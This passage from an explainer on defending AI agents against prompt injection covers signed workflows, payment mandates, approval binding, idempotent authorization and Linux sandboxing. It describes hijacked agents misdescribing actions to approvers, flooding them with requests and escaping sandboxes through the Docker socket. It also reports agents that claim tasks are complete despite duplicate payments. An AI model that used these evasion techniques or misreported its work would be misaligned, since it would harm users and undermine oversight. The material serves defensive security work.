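Requiring identical bytes for every argument would block harmless variations, so NCS has three ways to compare arguments with the signed step. Account numbers and web addresses must match exactly. A list of email recipients can be compared as a set, which ignores order and repetition. For invoice lines, the comparison ignores order but counts repetitions, because two identical 20-dollar items cost 40 dollars.

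Weng and colleagues tested what each part of the design contributes. They made three altered copies of a signed five-step workflow, one with two blocks swapped, one with a single byte changed, and one with an unsigned block added at the end. A version of NCS that checked only the signature on the head detected none of the changes and ran all three workflows to the end. Checking the digests block by block detected all three. Comparing the arguments is still necessary, because a model can propose the wrong call even when every block is genuine.

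The check also has to happen outside the model. An earlier defence, FATH, instructs the model to put trusted output between authentication tags, and ordinary software then extracts whatever is between them. Weng and colleagues wrote injections that instructed the model to put the attacker's answer inside the trusted tags, so the attacker didn't have to forge them. On question-answering tasks, this worked against GPT-5-Chat in 54% of cases.

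### NCS's results

On AgentDojo, the effect depended on the model:

| Model | Attack success without and with NCS | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with NCS | Tasks completed under attack, without and with NCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 69.4%, 0% | 83.3%, 75.0% | 55.6%, 69.4% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 69.4%, 0% | 58.3%, 58.3% | 30.6%, 50.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.4%, 8.3% | 50.0%, 44.4% | 41.7%, 33.3% |
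| GPT-5 Reasoning | 0%, 0% | 69.4%, 75.0% | 63.9%, 75.0% |

All of these percentages are multiples of 1/36, so the sample was probably 36 cases, compared with 949 in AgentCap's test. The differences of a few percentage points in ordinary tasks may reflect only two or three cases. All the remaining successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini used the same instruction, to mention a particular hotel in the answer.

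A second test used 85 cases in which the injected instructions specified the same tool as the user's request but different arguments, such as another account. Without NCS, the attack worked in 51.8% of cases with DeepSeek-Chat and in all cases with GPT-4o-mini. With NCS, it never worked. This is to be expected, since the signed step already contained the right arguments.

Without NCS, GPT-5 Reasoning produced a usable tool call in only 12 of the 85 cases, and eight of those contained the attacker's arguments. The attack's 9.4% success rate is therefore weak evidence that the model resisted it.

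Researchers raised the success rate of attacks on Llama3-8B from 3% to 84% by optimising them against that model. With NCS, the success rate was zero. The model still called the attacker's tool in 76% of cases, but the controller rejected those calls.

Weng and colleagues also ran 30 tasks from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work that agents find difficult. When there was no attack, the agent fully completed five tasks without NCS and four with it, and its average score for partial progress fell from 32.8% to 26.9% with NCS. When the files contained injected instructions, the agent without NCS followed them in six tasks and completed one. With NCS, it followed none and completed four.

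Checking the signature and the whole chain takes about a millisecond. But under attack, runs with NCS took about 18 times as long as runs without it, because the agent had to make a new plan each time the controller stopped it.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Weng and colleagues exclude open-ended agents, such as coding and research assistants, from the design. A person can sign a step only if they know what it is. When someone asks an agent to find out why a program crashes, the second command depends on the output of the first, so nobody can write the chain of commands in advance.

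They suggest that software could instead sign each step as the agent takes it. This would produce a log that nobody could later alter without detection, but it wouldn't give the same protection, because the signature would only show what the agent did and when, not that anyone had approved the step beforehand.

Even the invoice task is barely suited to signed permission, because the employee has to know the supplier's account and the amount before signing, and by then has done most of the work. Letting the agent choose the account from a list of registered suppliers makes it more useful, but also allows a payment to the wrong supplier on the list. Weng and colleagues accept that a conventional workflow program is enough when all the inputs are structured. NCS is meant for procedures with fixed steps but documents that still need interpreting.

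### Signed limits on later purchases

Users often need to give a shopping agent permission before anyone knows exactly what it will do. A user might want a pair of shoes when the price drops below 100 dollars, without knowing when that will happen or which shop will have them. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) handles this with mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy and how much it may pay. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reported in April 2026 that the protocol will feed into new specifications from the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards.

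The current AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the money. Each can be open, which sets limits on a future purchase, or closed, which authorizes one particular purchase. Older descriptions of AP2 use other names, such as Intent Mandate and Cart Mandate.

If the user is present at the checkout, they approve the closed mandates directly. Otherwise the process has more steps:

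1. The agent drafts open mandates with the user's limits, an expiry time and the agent's own public key.
2. A "trusted surface", which is an interface that contains no language model, shows the limits to the user and has the mandates signed if the user agrees.
3. Later, the agent finds a suitable offer, and the merchant signs the exact contents of the basket.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that basket with its own key. Digests tie them to the basket and to the open mandates.
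5. The merchant checks the goods against the signed limits, and the company that supplies the payment credential checks the payment. Ordinary deterministic code has to do these checks, even if either company also uses an agent.

In an example from AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the user's open mandate lets an agent pay one named merchant up to 200 dollars within the next hour. The agent presents a closed mandate for a 199-dollar payment to that merchant, and the payment passes. A price of 210 dollars or a different merchant would fail. A closed mandate from someone who had stolen the open one would also fail, because it must be signed with the agent's key. The example also ties the payment to a separate mandate for the goods, which allows one pair of gold trainers.

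The other limits include the payment method, the dates, how often the agent may buy, and a total budget. Like the daily cap in Ray's policy P2, the budget requires somebody to add up the earlier payments, because the signed text can't contain a total that keeps changing. Preventing the agent from using one mandate for several purchases at once also requires a rule beyond the signature.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes preventing prompt injection as infeasible and treats every agent as a possible attacker. A hijacked agent may still choose a bad product, but it can't exceed the limits in the user's signed mandate if the companies check them properly. The protection depends on which limits the user signed. If the mandate limits the amount but doesn't list allowed merchants, the agent can spend the money at the attacker's shop.

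The agent drafts those limits, so a hijacked agent could propose very generous ones, which the user might approve without reading closely. AP2 also lets the company that provides the agent sign with its own key instead of the user's, after the user consents. A merchant who accepts such a mandate trusts that company to have asked the user and to have kept its key away from the agent.

AP2 also shows how software can avoid some problems with canonical form. The merchant's signed basket is sent as an encoded string, and everyone hashes that string without rebuilding it from its parts. This guarantees that they all hash the same bytes, but they still have to agree on what the bytes mean. The specification requires the limits on a single payment to be whole numbers of cents, so 20000 means 200 dollars. But its short example gives a range of 10.00 to 100.50, which looks like dollars. A company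 that read 20000 as dollars would allow a 20,000-dollar purchase, and the signature on the mandate would still be valid.

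## Tying a human approval to the action that runs

When an employee signs a payment, the signature protects them only if the screen showed the payment they were signing. A hijacked agent that writes its own approval requests could display "Pay ACME-001 500 dollars" while submitting a transfer to the attacker's account. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) propose that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval and the approval commits to exactly the action that runs.

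### Independent factors and linked payments

The first part comes from multi-factor authentication. A bank that asks for a password and a code from the customer's phone relies on the two being independent, so a thief who steals the password still doesn't have the code. If the customer types both into the same phishing page, the thief gets both and the second factor gives no extra protection.

An agent that asks "Shall I go ahead?" in its own chat has the same weakness, because anyone who controls the agent or can write in the chat can supply the answer. Kodathala and colleagues cite the red-team study *Agents of Chaos*, in which an agent asked for confirmation twice before a destructive reset. Someone other than the agent's owner had requested the reset, and that same person gave both confirmations.

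The second part comes from European payment rules. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires "dynamic linking" for remote electronic payments. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. The bank may accept each code only once, and it must protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering. The regulation also requires independence, in that a breach of one authentication element must not compromise the others. (Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation* (2026) describes the new EU rules that are due to replace the wider framework.)

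An amount and a payee describe a payment fairly completely, but they say little about an email or a shell command. The test for agents therefore requires the approval to cover every argument. Many agents already ask for some kind of approval, including 15 of 21 production systems in a survey that Kodathala and colleagues cite, but several common designs fail one part of the test or both:

| Approval | Problem |
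|---|---|
| A "yes" in the agent's own chat | Anyone who can write in the chat can answer |
| A card on the user's phone with text from the agent | The user approves a description, which may be false |
| A one-time code that the user gives to the agent | The code works for any action |
| A signed approval of the whole run | Someone can change the action afterwards |

### How Agent Step-Up handles a payment

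To test the criterion, Kodathala and colleagues built a reference design called Agent Step-Up. Its gateway runs on a separate machine that the agent can't reach except by sending requests, and only the gateway can carry out consequential actions. The invoice payment would go through six steps:

1. The agent sends the gateway a tool call and, if it likes, an explanation in its own words.
2. The gateway puts the call into a canonical form, the "effect descriptor", and computes its digest. The descriptor records the tool, the kind of effect, every argument with its type, all recipients and other targets, the user, the session and an expiry time. It leaves out the agent's explanation.
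3. A fixed policy allows the call, denies it or requires approval. If the call needs approval, the gateway stores the descriptor and gives the agent nothing but an identifier.
4. The employee opens a page on their phone, which comes straight from the gateway. It shows a card that ordinary code has generated from the descriptor.
5. If the employee approves, a passkey on the phone signs a challenge that commits to the digest. A passkey is a private key that stays on the user's device and signs only after the user unlocks it.
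6. The agent retries with the identifier. The gateway marks the approval as used and executes the descriptor it stored in step 3.

Because of the last step, the agent never supplies the call that runs. If the agent sends the arguments again and their digest has changed, the gateway rejects the request and no call runs.

The phone signs this challenge:

c = H(canon{tag, h, id, n, g})

Here h is the digest of the action, id is the approval's identifier, and n is a random value that makes the challenge unique. If the employee also grants a standing permission, g is its digest. The tag marks the signature as an Agent Step-Up approval. The fields have labels because joining the values without them could produce the same text for two different approvals. For example, "12" followed by "3" and "1" followed by "23" both give "123".

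Unlike the shared-key records of Kodathala's earlier gateway, aiAuthZ, this signature lets an outsider check an approval without being able to forge one.

Ticking an "allow similar" box creates a standing permission. The gateway, not the agent, writes its terms from the approved call. Accounts, recipients, file paths and web addresses must stay the same, but the amount can vary up to a cap and free text can vary up to a maximum length. The permission also has an expiry time and limits on the number of uses and the total amount, and it works only for the same tool in the same session.

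### The card and the signature

The European rules require the payer to see the payee and amount, but a dishonest agent can make even accurate information hard to read. It might put the harmful part of a command after thousands of blank characters, pushing it off the screen, or give an argument a name that looks like one of the card's trusted labels.

The card has fixed rules against such tricks. It shows invisible characters as a visible marker with a count, and keeps names chosen by the agent in a separate section. The title lists every recipient. Values appear in quotation marks with their types, so two different actions never produce the same card. The agent's explanation is collapsed by default and labelled as untrusted. The gateway also rejects any call with two amounts, since an attacker could add a negative amount to make the total look small.

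Suppose a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, but the agent has been hijacked and adds a blind copy to an outside address. The agent describes the email accurately but leaves out the blind copy. Kodathala and colleagues gave this description to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved the email, but all refused when they read the card, which listed both recipients.

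When the device signs a challenge with the passkey, it doesn't display what the challenge means, so the employee sees only what the web page shows. An attacker who controlled the page could show one card and obtain a signature for a different action. The agent can't do this in Agent Step-Up, because the gateway serves the page directly to the phone, but the employee still has to trust the page and the gateway, which are both part of the trusted computing base.

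Kodathala and colleagues base their proofs on three assumptions: the page is honest, only the device's owner can register a user's first passkey, and the user decides from the card's trusted fields. They checked the design with Tamarin, a tool that proves properties of security protocols or finds attacks on them. Under all three assumptions, no action that needs approval can run unless the user approved it, and no approval can be used twice. When they removed any one of them, Tamarin found an attack.

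Without the assumption about trusted fields, for example, the agent can request a payment of 500 to an attacker and explain it as "send 5 to alice". A user who reads only the explanation would approve the payment. The signature would be valid for the payment to the attacker, so the record would later show that the user's phone signed it.

### Approvals in existing software

Khan's tests, described earlier, showed that other actions can run while an approval is pending. Kodathala and colleagues asked whether the approved action itself can change. They tested nine agent frameworks with a scripted stand-in for the model and read the code of a tenth, OpenClaw. Two of the ten frameworks have two approval mechanisms each, so the audit has twelve rows.

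They could measure binding in eight of those rows. Three passed: the OpenAI Agents SDK, the code approval in Microsoft's AutoGen, and the Python software for MCP. Google's framework partly passed. It rejected changed arguments when someone resumed the run, but a person who could edit the stored session could still substitute others. The other four failed. LangGraph, Agno and Pydantic AI take the arguments from a saved state or message history when the run resumes, so whoever supplies it can change the action after approval. In CrewAI, later code can alter arguments that earlier code approved, which the audit rates as a minor problem.

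Other weaknesses were more common. In five rows, an approval worked only once in normal use but worked again if someone restored an earlier state of the run, because it had no identifier or expiry time of its own. The team could measure flooding in seven mechanisms, and none of them limited the number of requests. As far as they could tell from the documentation and code, no framework produced an approval record that an outsider could verify. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual proposal and not a standard, describes a portable format for such records.

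These results describe default behaviour, and a careful developer could fix several of the problems, for instance by letting only a trusted service resume runs. But a developer who adds an approval pause to a payment agent would probably assume that the approved payment is the one that runs, and in half of the measured cases that assumption might be wrong.

Payment and governance software did better. In AP2, the signed mandates withstood every attempt to change an amount or payee. However, the sample display shows a name chosen by the merchant, while the signed limits refer to the merchant's identifier, so two different merchants could look the same to the user. The budget limit also failed when nobody kept the running total it needs.

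Kodathala and colleagues found that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit was the strongest outside design they tested. Its digest covers the whole action, each approval works once, and a language model's advice can't count as a human approval. The toolkit encodes some decimal numbers in a non-standard way, so software in another programming language might reject a valid approval, which is inconvenient but fails closed. It also accepted 50 pending requests at once, because it leaves rate limits to the surrounding software.

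### What binding and the card each prevent

In 27,108 scripted trials, a compromised agent attacked different approval designs. Four of the attacks came after the user had approved something: changing the arguments, using an approval twice, extending a permission to a new recipient, and redirecting a file link. All four succeeded every time against an approval that covered only the run or session, and none succeeded against Agent Step-Up. These results follow fairly directly from the design, since a gateway that executes its own stored copy gives the agent nothing to change.

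Binding does not help if the user approves the wrong action. To test this case, Kodathala and colleagues replayed 609 attacks from AgentDojo. In each one, the agent described the action the user expected while requesting the attacker's action. When the card showed the agent's own text, 54% of the attacks succeeded. With the trusted card, 3% did, all through actions that the policy allowed without user approval, such as fetching a web page.

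The 3% figure comes from a simulated approver that compares the whole card with the user's request and never makes a mistake, which no person can match. Another simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible. For that approver, the trusted card made no difference, and 54% of attacks still succeeded. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%. This seems a good reason to leave it off the card, although users may want to know why the agent is asking.

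In the same tests, a card that followed the European payment rules too literally, showing only the payee and amount, let through 20% of attacks, compared with 6% for the full card. The shorter card doesn't show an email's text, so the approver can't see when an injected email has the right recipient but the wrong text. The agent described its actions honestly in these tests, and the simulated approver missed some differences.

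Some companies already use language models to approve actions. The 15 models in the blind-copy example came from nine companies, and each judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked a little suspicious. The models caught 30% of the attacks when they read the agent's descriptions and 98% when they read the trusted card. They never caught a hidden recipient, a forged description or a padded command from the description alone, because it contained no sign of the attack. They caught 96% of attacks that used look-alike web addresses, because the agent had repeated the suspicious address in its description.

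With the card, the models also refused 16% of the harmless requests, compared with none when they read the descriptions. The stated reason for 88 of the 103 refusals was that the message contained placeholder text, such as "<report placeholder>", which the test used to avoid including real documents. Without those refusals, the rate would be about 2%. A company could still see a milder version of this problem, because a card that shows more gives the approver more to object to.

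### People as approvers

No human subjects took part in these tests. Two other studies suggest that people are much worse approvers than the simulated ones.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each decide on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
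|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Exact arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Showing the exact arguments helped, but people who saw them still approved more than four in ten unsafe requests. One of the study's scenarios shows why. A user asks an agent to send an external auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, file name and recipient all look right. A card like Agent Step-Up's would show them accurately, but it would not show that the agent had put the raw rows in the file several steps earlier.

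The study had only 20 people per display, and Hossain and colleagues describe it as exploratory. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. The "exact arguments" display was also simpler than Agent Step-Up's card, which adds risk notes and flags hidden text.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40.3% of the time. Among them, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, and 35% allowed the agent to permanently delete an old timesheet. The descriptions of the actions were honest, and there was no attacker. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since people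 can welcome help they didn't ask for.

Another group in Yan's study could write standing rules in advance. Of their 140 rules, 114 required the agent to ask each time, and participants then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions it asked about. The rules therefore postponed most decisions and did not make people stricter.

### Flooding and the second device

An attacker who needs only one mistaken approval can keep sending requests. In the flooding test, the compromised agent made up to 30 different harmful requests in one session. The simulated approver read the main fields of each card but missed some differences, such as a small change in an email address. Without limits, at least one attack always got through.

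Agent Step-Up allows one pending card per session and six calls a minute, and it locks the agent out after three refusals. With limits like these, flooding still succeeded in 45% to 60% of sessions. The limits give an attacker fewer chances, but each remaining request depends on the approver. The success rate depends on how often Kodathala and colleagues assumed a person would miss a difference, so it is only a rough guide to what would happen with real users.

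People might stay more alert if they are asked for approval less often. In a simulation where each request made a person more likely to approve the next one carelessly, 35% of attacks succeeded when the policy required approval for everything, and 62% when it required none. When it required approval only for amounts and new payees, 31% succeeded, but most of those attacks were actions that ran without any approval. The best policy depended on the assumptions about fatigue.

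The phone itself added nothing measurable. Kodathala and colleagues compared it with a trusted card on the agent's own computer, with no second device and no signature. Results were the same in 137 of 140 combinations of attack and approver, and in every AgentDojo test. The other three differed only because the phone version offered standing permissions. Kodathala and colleagues point out that matching results were inevitable because the simulated attacker never controlled the computer's display. A separate device is still useful if malware might take over the computer, or if someone later needs to prove what the employee signed.

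Even an exact approval covers only the call, so a command can match its approval and still have wider effects, for example because a project's own settings start other programs. Wang (2026) found in *Approval Laundering* that a token tied to the call's fields can't detect this.

### One approval and two payments

Now suppose the employee approves the right payment and the bank sends 500 dollars to the supplier, but the bank's confirmation gets lost. The agent's request times out, and the agent can't tell whether the request or the reply was lost, so it asks to make the payment again.

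A single-use token doesn't necessarily prevent a second payment. The bank would reject a used token, but the software that issues tokens may create a new one if it tracks only token numbers. A supplier could then be paid twice when an employee approved only one payment, even though each token was used once. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this "semantic replay" in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*. Their solution, CapLease, keeps a lasting record of the authorization itself.

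CapLease first gives the action an identity:

σ = (P_u, h_c, h_a, R)

P_u is the user, h_c and h_a are digests that fix the operation and its complete arguments, and R is the resource it affects. The authorization is then

α = (σ, e_u, b)

where e_u identifies one particular confirmation by the user and b is the number of times the action may run. For the invoice, b is 1.

Neither formula includes a token number. The agent, session and task aren't part of the identity either, although CapLease stores them as restrictions on who may use the authorization. The database allows only one record for each combination of σ and e_u. If the agent restarts, or hands the job to another agent that asks for the same payment, the software finds the existing record instead of creating a new one.

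The confirmation has to be part of the identity because a company may owe a supplier two separate payments of 500 dollars. Both payments have the same σ, but the employee confirms each one separately, so each has its own e_u. But if the software responds to a timeout by showing the employee a new approval card, and the employee approves again, CapLease will count this as permission for a second payment. Xu and colleagues therefore require every retry of the same confirmation request to return the same e_u. Agent Step-Up could have a similar problem, since it uses each approval only once but doesn't stop an agent from requesting another.

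The software also has to recognise the same payment when the agent writes it differently. In a test on 324 pairs of equivalent calls, rules written for each tool reduced the share wrongly treated as different actions from 13.9% to 0.9%. The rules didn't treat any of 324 pairs with different effects as the same action.

### Issued, prepared, committed

Each permitted use of an authorization goes through three states.

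| State | What has happened | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | The record exists, but nobody has started the payment | An agent can start it, or the user can revoke it |
| Prepared | One program has claimed the payment, which may or may not have reached the bank | The software can retry the same payment |
| Committed | The bank's receipt has arrived | This use is finished |

The change from issued to prepared happens in a single indivisible step, so if several programs try to make the payment at once, only one succeeds. Xu and colleagues tested this with eight programs at a time for each of 282 high-risk actions and found no case in which two got through. A revocation has to come before the payment is prepared, because after that the software can't confirm that the money hasn't been sent.

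During this step, the database also creates a key for the payment:

k = H(ν ‖ j ‖ tool)

Here ν is the record's number and j identifies which of the b permitted uses this is. The software sends the same k to the bank with the payment and every retry, and commits the use only when the bank returns a receipt with that k.

The aim is to guarantee that

N_effect ≤ N_admit ≤ N_issue ≤ b

N_issue is the number of uses CapLease has made available, N_admit is the number it has allowed to start, and N_effect is the number of payments that happen. CapLease can guarantee the two inequalities on the right by itself because they concern only its own database. The inequality on the left, that each use leads to at most one payment, also depends on the bank.

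The database and the bank can't update their records in the same instant, so there is always a moment when the bank may have paid while the database still lists the payment as "prepared". If the software crashes then, retrying could pay twice, but not retrying could mean the payment is never made. The retry is safe if the bank is idempotent, meaning that it stores k and, when it receives k again, returns the earlier result without moving more money. In 12,000 tests that killed and restarted the software at various points, a service with this property made no duplicate payments. A service without it made duplicates even though the database was working correctly.

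As with SoundGate, the choice of key matters. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent, the type of action, its contents and a block of time. This method needs no record of the approval, but a retry in the next block would get a new key, and two genuine payments of the same amount in the same block would share a key. CapLease avoids both problems by taking the key from the authorization record.

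When a service doesn't accept idempotency keys, the software can check whether the payment went through before retrying it. According to *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, this leaves a small window in which simultaneous retries can still produce duplicates.

### How often agents repeat an action

Xu and colleagues measured repeated requests in 10,152 runs, using 282 high-risk actions and three model families. After each action, the agent received one of four uncertain outcomes.

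| Outcome | Runs in which the agent proposed the same action again |
|---|---|
| Lost confirmation | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |

The overall rate was 39.8%, ranging from 36% to 44% between model families. A repeated proposal isn't necessarily a mistake, because a payment that really failed has to be retried. With ordinary single-use tokens, however, the software issued a new token for each of the 4,036 repeated requests, while CapLease issued none. A version that kept the whole record on a server and gave the agent's software only a reference to it did equally well, so the protection comes from the lasting record, not the token's format.

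Xu and colleagues also tested SUDP, an earlier protocol that ties each approval to a digest of the action. SUDP rejected any grant that had already been used, but it issued a new one for every repeated request. This result may understate SUDP's protection, because Kodathala and colleagues describe it as requiring a fresh signature from the user's device for each grant. If so, a second payment would at least have needed a second approval.

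The strongest models can do much better when their instructions are explicit. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), frontier models told to act exactly once made a duplicate change in only 0.5% of runs after a lost confirmation, because they checked before trying again. Weaker models made one in 18% of runs. These figures count completed duplicates, so they aren't directly comparable with CapLease's rates of repeated proposals.

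Even when the model behaves well, other software can duplicate its actions by retrying on its behalf. Automatic retries in the client software reduced the share of actions that ran exactly once from 72% to 50%. Even a client with perfect information about pending requests reached only 87% with the existing services, some of which didn't accept keys. The share rose to 99% when every service accepted keys and a guard attached them. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, so users can't rely on it to tell them about the remaining failures.

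## Gating system calls

Approvals and idempotency keys protect an action only if the agent's request reaches the software that checks them. A shell command can bypass that software, but it can't open a file or contact a server without going through the kernel. A gate in the kernel can therefore apply rules to whatever the command does, including the programs it starts.

### One command and its system calls

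A program can do arithmetic and rearrange its own memory without help. To open a file, start another program or use the network, it has to make a system call. It puts a number that identifies the request, along with a few arguments, into the processor's registers (small storage slots) and passes control to the kernel, which carries out the request or returns an error.

Suppose the invoice agent has saved its total in a file and runs this command to send it to the accounting service:

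`curl --json @total.json https://accounts.example.com`

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, list four main system calls for a command of this form.

| System call | What the program requests | What it puts in the registers |
|---|---|---|
| `openat` | Open `total.json` | A pointer to the file's name, and a code for "read only" |
| `read` | Copy the contents into memory | The number of the open file, a pointer to free memory, a length |
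| `connect` | Connect to the server | The number of a network socket, a pointer to the server's address and port |
| `sendto` | Send the data | The number of the socket, a pointer to the data, a length |

A pointer is a number that gives a location in memory. The register therefore doesn't contain the file's name, only the place where the program has stored it. Once the kernel has opened the file, the program refers to it by a short number called a file descriptor. (The real command makes many more calls, for example to load libraries and create the socket.)

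The agent could have uploaded the total in other ways. A tool call might make the orchestration layer start `curl`, a Python script might use a web library, and a compiled program might contain its own networking code. Each has to open its connection through the kernel, so one rule about connections covers them all, and nobody has to read the script or work out what the compiled program does first.

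The rule has to cover the right processes. An agent's sandbox usually restricts a command and everything it starts, but not programs that were already running. If the command can send requests to one of those programs, it may be able to get that program to do what the sandbox blocks, which is another case of a confused deputy. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a guide to its coding agent Claude Code, gives the example of Docker, a program that manages containers and accepts requests through a local socket. A sandboxed command that can use this socket effectively has access to the whole machine.

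### Seccomp filters

Seccomp lets a process give the kernel a small filter program, which the kernel runs before each system call the process makes. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, the filter receives the call's number, the values in the registers and the type of processor interface. The filter can allow the call, allow and log it, return an error, send the process a signal, or kill the thread or the whole process. It can also pass the decision to another program. If a process has several filters, the kernel applies the strictest result.

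A filter can forbid `connect` altogether. It can also stop a program from creating internet sockets while allowing local ones, because the kind of socket is passed as a number in a register. But it can't allow `openat` for an invoice and forbid it for a password file. Both calls have the same system call number and pass the file name as a pointer, which the kernel doesn't let filters follow.

Any process can install a filter on itself if it first gives up the ability to gain extra privileges. Programs it starts later inherit the filter. The filter runs on every system call, and each additional filter adds time, although the Linux kernel documentation doesn't give figures.

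Seccomp is mainly meant to reduce the kernel code that a program can reach, since bugs in that code might let the program escape its restrictions. Its developers stress that call filtering isn't a sandbox by itself. A filter also has to check which processor interface a call uses, because some machines support several and the same call number can mean different calls in each.

### Landlock

Landlock lets a process give up some of its own access to files and the network, and the kernel enforces the reduced access from then on. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes rules that each name a part of the file system and the actions allowed there, such as reading, writing, running programs or deleting files. Rules could let the invoice script read the invoice folder and the system's program files, and write in one output folder. The kernel would then block the script from opening the user's password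 file.

The network rules are much coarser because they specify port numbers, not servers. Encrypted web traffic normally uses port 443, so a script allowed to connect to the accounting service on that port can also connect to an attacker's server on it. A company needs another control, such as a proxy, to restrict the destination.

Landlock checks a program's access to a file when the program opens it. It does not check later reads and writes through the same file descriptor, even if the process opened the file before restricting itself. The software that starts the agent's command therefore has to close sensitive files first.

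A process can use Landlock without administrator rights. Once it has imposed a restriction, it can't remove it. It can only add more, up to 16 layers, and every program it starts inherits them. *Landlock LSM* (Salaün, 2025) includes the design principle that the checks must not slow down file access by processes that don't use Landlock. Any processing overhead should affect only the restricted processes.

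Salaün lists `chmod` and `chown`, which change a file's permissions and owner, among the calls that Landlock can't currently restrict.

The recommended way of using Landlock also differs from what a gate for agents needs. Older kernels support fewer kinds of rule, so Salaün advises developers to apply whatever the machine supports. In the sample code, a program that finds no Landlock support prints a message and continues unrestricted. That is sensible when Landlock is only an extra protection, since the program would otherwise not run at all. But software that relies on Landlock to contain an agent should refuse to start the agent's command in that case, because the command would run unrestricted.

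### Security-module hooks and eBPF programs

Landlock is one of several Linux security modules. The kernel calls these modules at points in its code known as hooks before it carries out an operation. By the time it reaches a hook, it has usually found the actual file, socket or region of memory involved, so a module can base its decision on that object.

Administrators can add their own checks at these hooks without writing a whole module by using eBPF programs, small programs that the kernel examines for safety before loading. The Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs* includes an example that runs when a process tries to change the permissions on part of its memory. If that part belongs to the heap, where programs keep their working data, the eBPF program returns a "permission denied" error. It could also record the attempt.

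An eBPF program can enforce rules that Landlock cannot express, and an administrator can load or remove it while the machine is running. However, loading one requires administrator privileges, and the program applies to the whole system unless its author limits it to certain processes. A mistake in it could therefore affect every program on the machine, whereas a mistake in a Landlock policy affects the process that adopted it. The check also adds some work each time any process reaches the hook.

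### Tracing, from Janus to seccomp notifications

A tracer is a separate program that the kernel notifies when another program makes a system call. With seccomp, the notification comes before the call runs, and the tracer can let the call go ahead, skip it or replace it with a different one. The tracer can also read the other program's memory, so it can find file names that a seccomp filter can't reach and apply any rule its author can code.

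This flexibility adds delay, because each call the tracer handles must wait for a second program to run and respond. A seccomp filter can reduce the delay by sending only a few kinds of call to the tracer and allowing or blocking the rest itself. If no tracer is attached, the calls that the filter would send to it fail, so this arrangement fails closed.

Early systems for confining untrusted programs intercepted system calls in this way. Janus, which researchers at Berkeley presented in 1996, confined the helper programs that opened files downloaded from the internet. Systrace, which Niels Provos published in 2003, let users write a policy for each program that covered its system calls and their arguments. Researchers found that in such systems, a call's arguments could change after the monitor checked them but before the kernel used them.

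Later designs avoid this problem. Seccomp filters use only the register values, which the program can't alter during the call. Landlock and the other security modules check the object the kernel has already found, so they don't have to interpret a file name separately. Salaün gives the same reason for not leaving such checks to an ordinary program, which may also imitate the kernel's rules slightly wrongly.

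Sometimes an outside program still has to decide whether to allow a system call. The Linux kernel documentation advises tracers to copy all the arguments into their own memory before deciding. A newer feature, seccomp user notification, lets a supervising program carry out the request itself. The supervisor can open the approved file and pass the open file descriptor to the restricted program, so the kernel never has to read the file name from that program's memory.

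### Containers and microVMs

These mechanisms control individual operations. Another approach gives the agent a separate environment that contains only what it needs. Linux does this with namespaces, which give a group of processes their own view of part of the system, such as its files, network connections or list of running programs. Khan's closed network for SoundGate was a namespace of this kind. A container combines several namespaces, usually with seccomp filters and other limits.

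The agent's command can't open the password file if the file isn't in the container. But Salaün points out that namespaces weren't designed for access control and don't allow fine-grained restrictions. They can also increase the risk. On many systems, any user can create a "user namespace" and hold full administrator powers inside it, which gives an untrusted program access to kernel code it couldn't normally reach. The latest version of Landlock can prevent a process from creating new namespaces or using such powers.

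All containers on a machine also share the host's kernel. If the agent's program exploits a serious bug in that kernel, it may be able to take control of the host and all the other containers.

A microVM is a small virtual machine with few simulated devices and its own kernel. System calls from the agent's programs go to this guest kernel, so a bug there gives an attacker control of the microVM but not of the host. To reach the host, the attacker would also need a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine, which usually exposes much less code. However, the company has to start and store a second kernel for each microVM, and sharing files with the microVM takes more work.

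The stronger boundary also prevents the host from seeing which files a program opens. When a program in a microVM opens a file on its virtual disk, the guest kernel handles the `openat` call, and the host receives only requests to read blocks of data. A rule about particular files therefore has to be enforced inside the guest.

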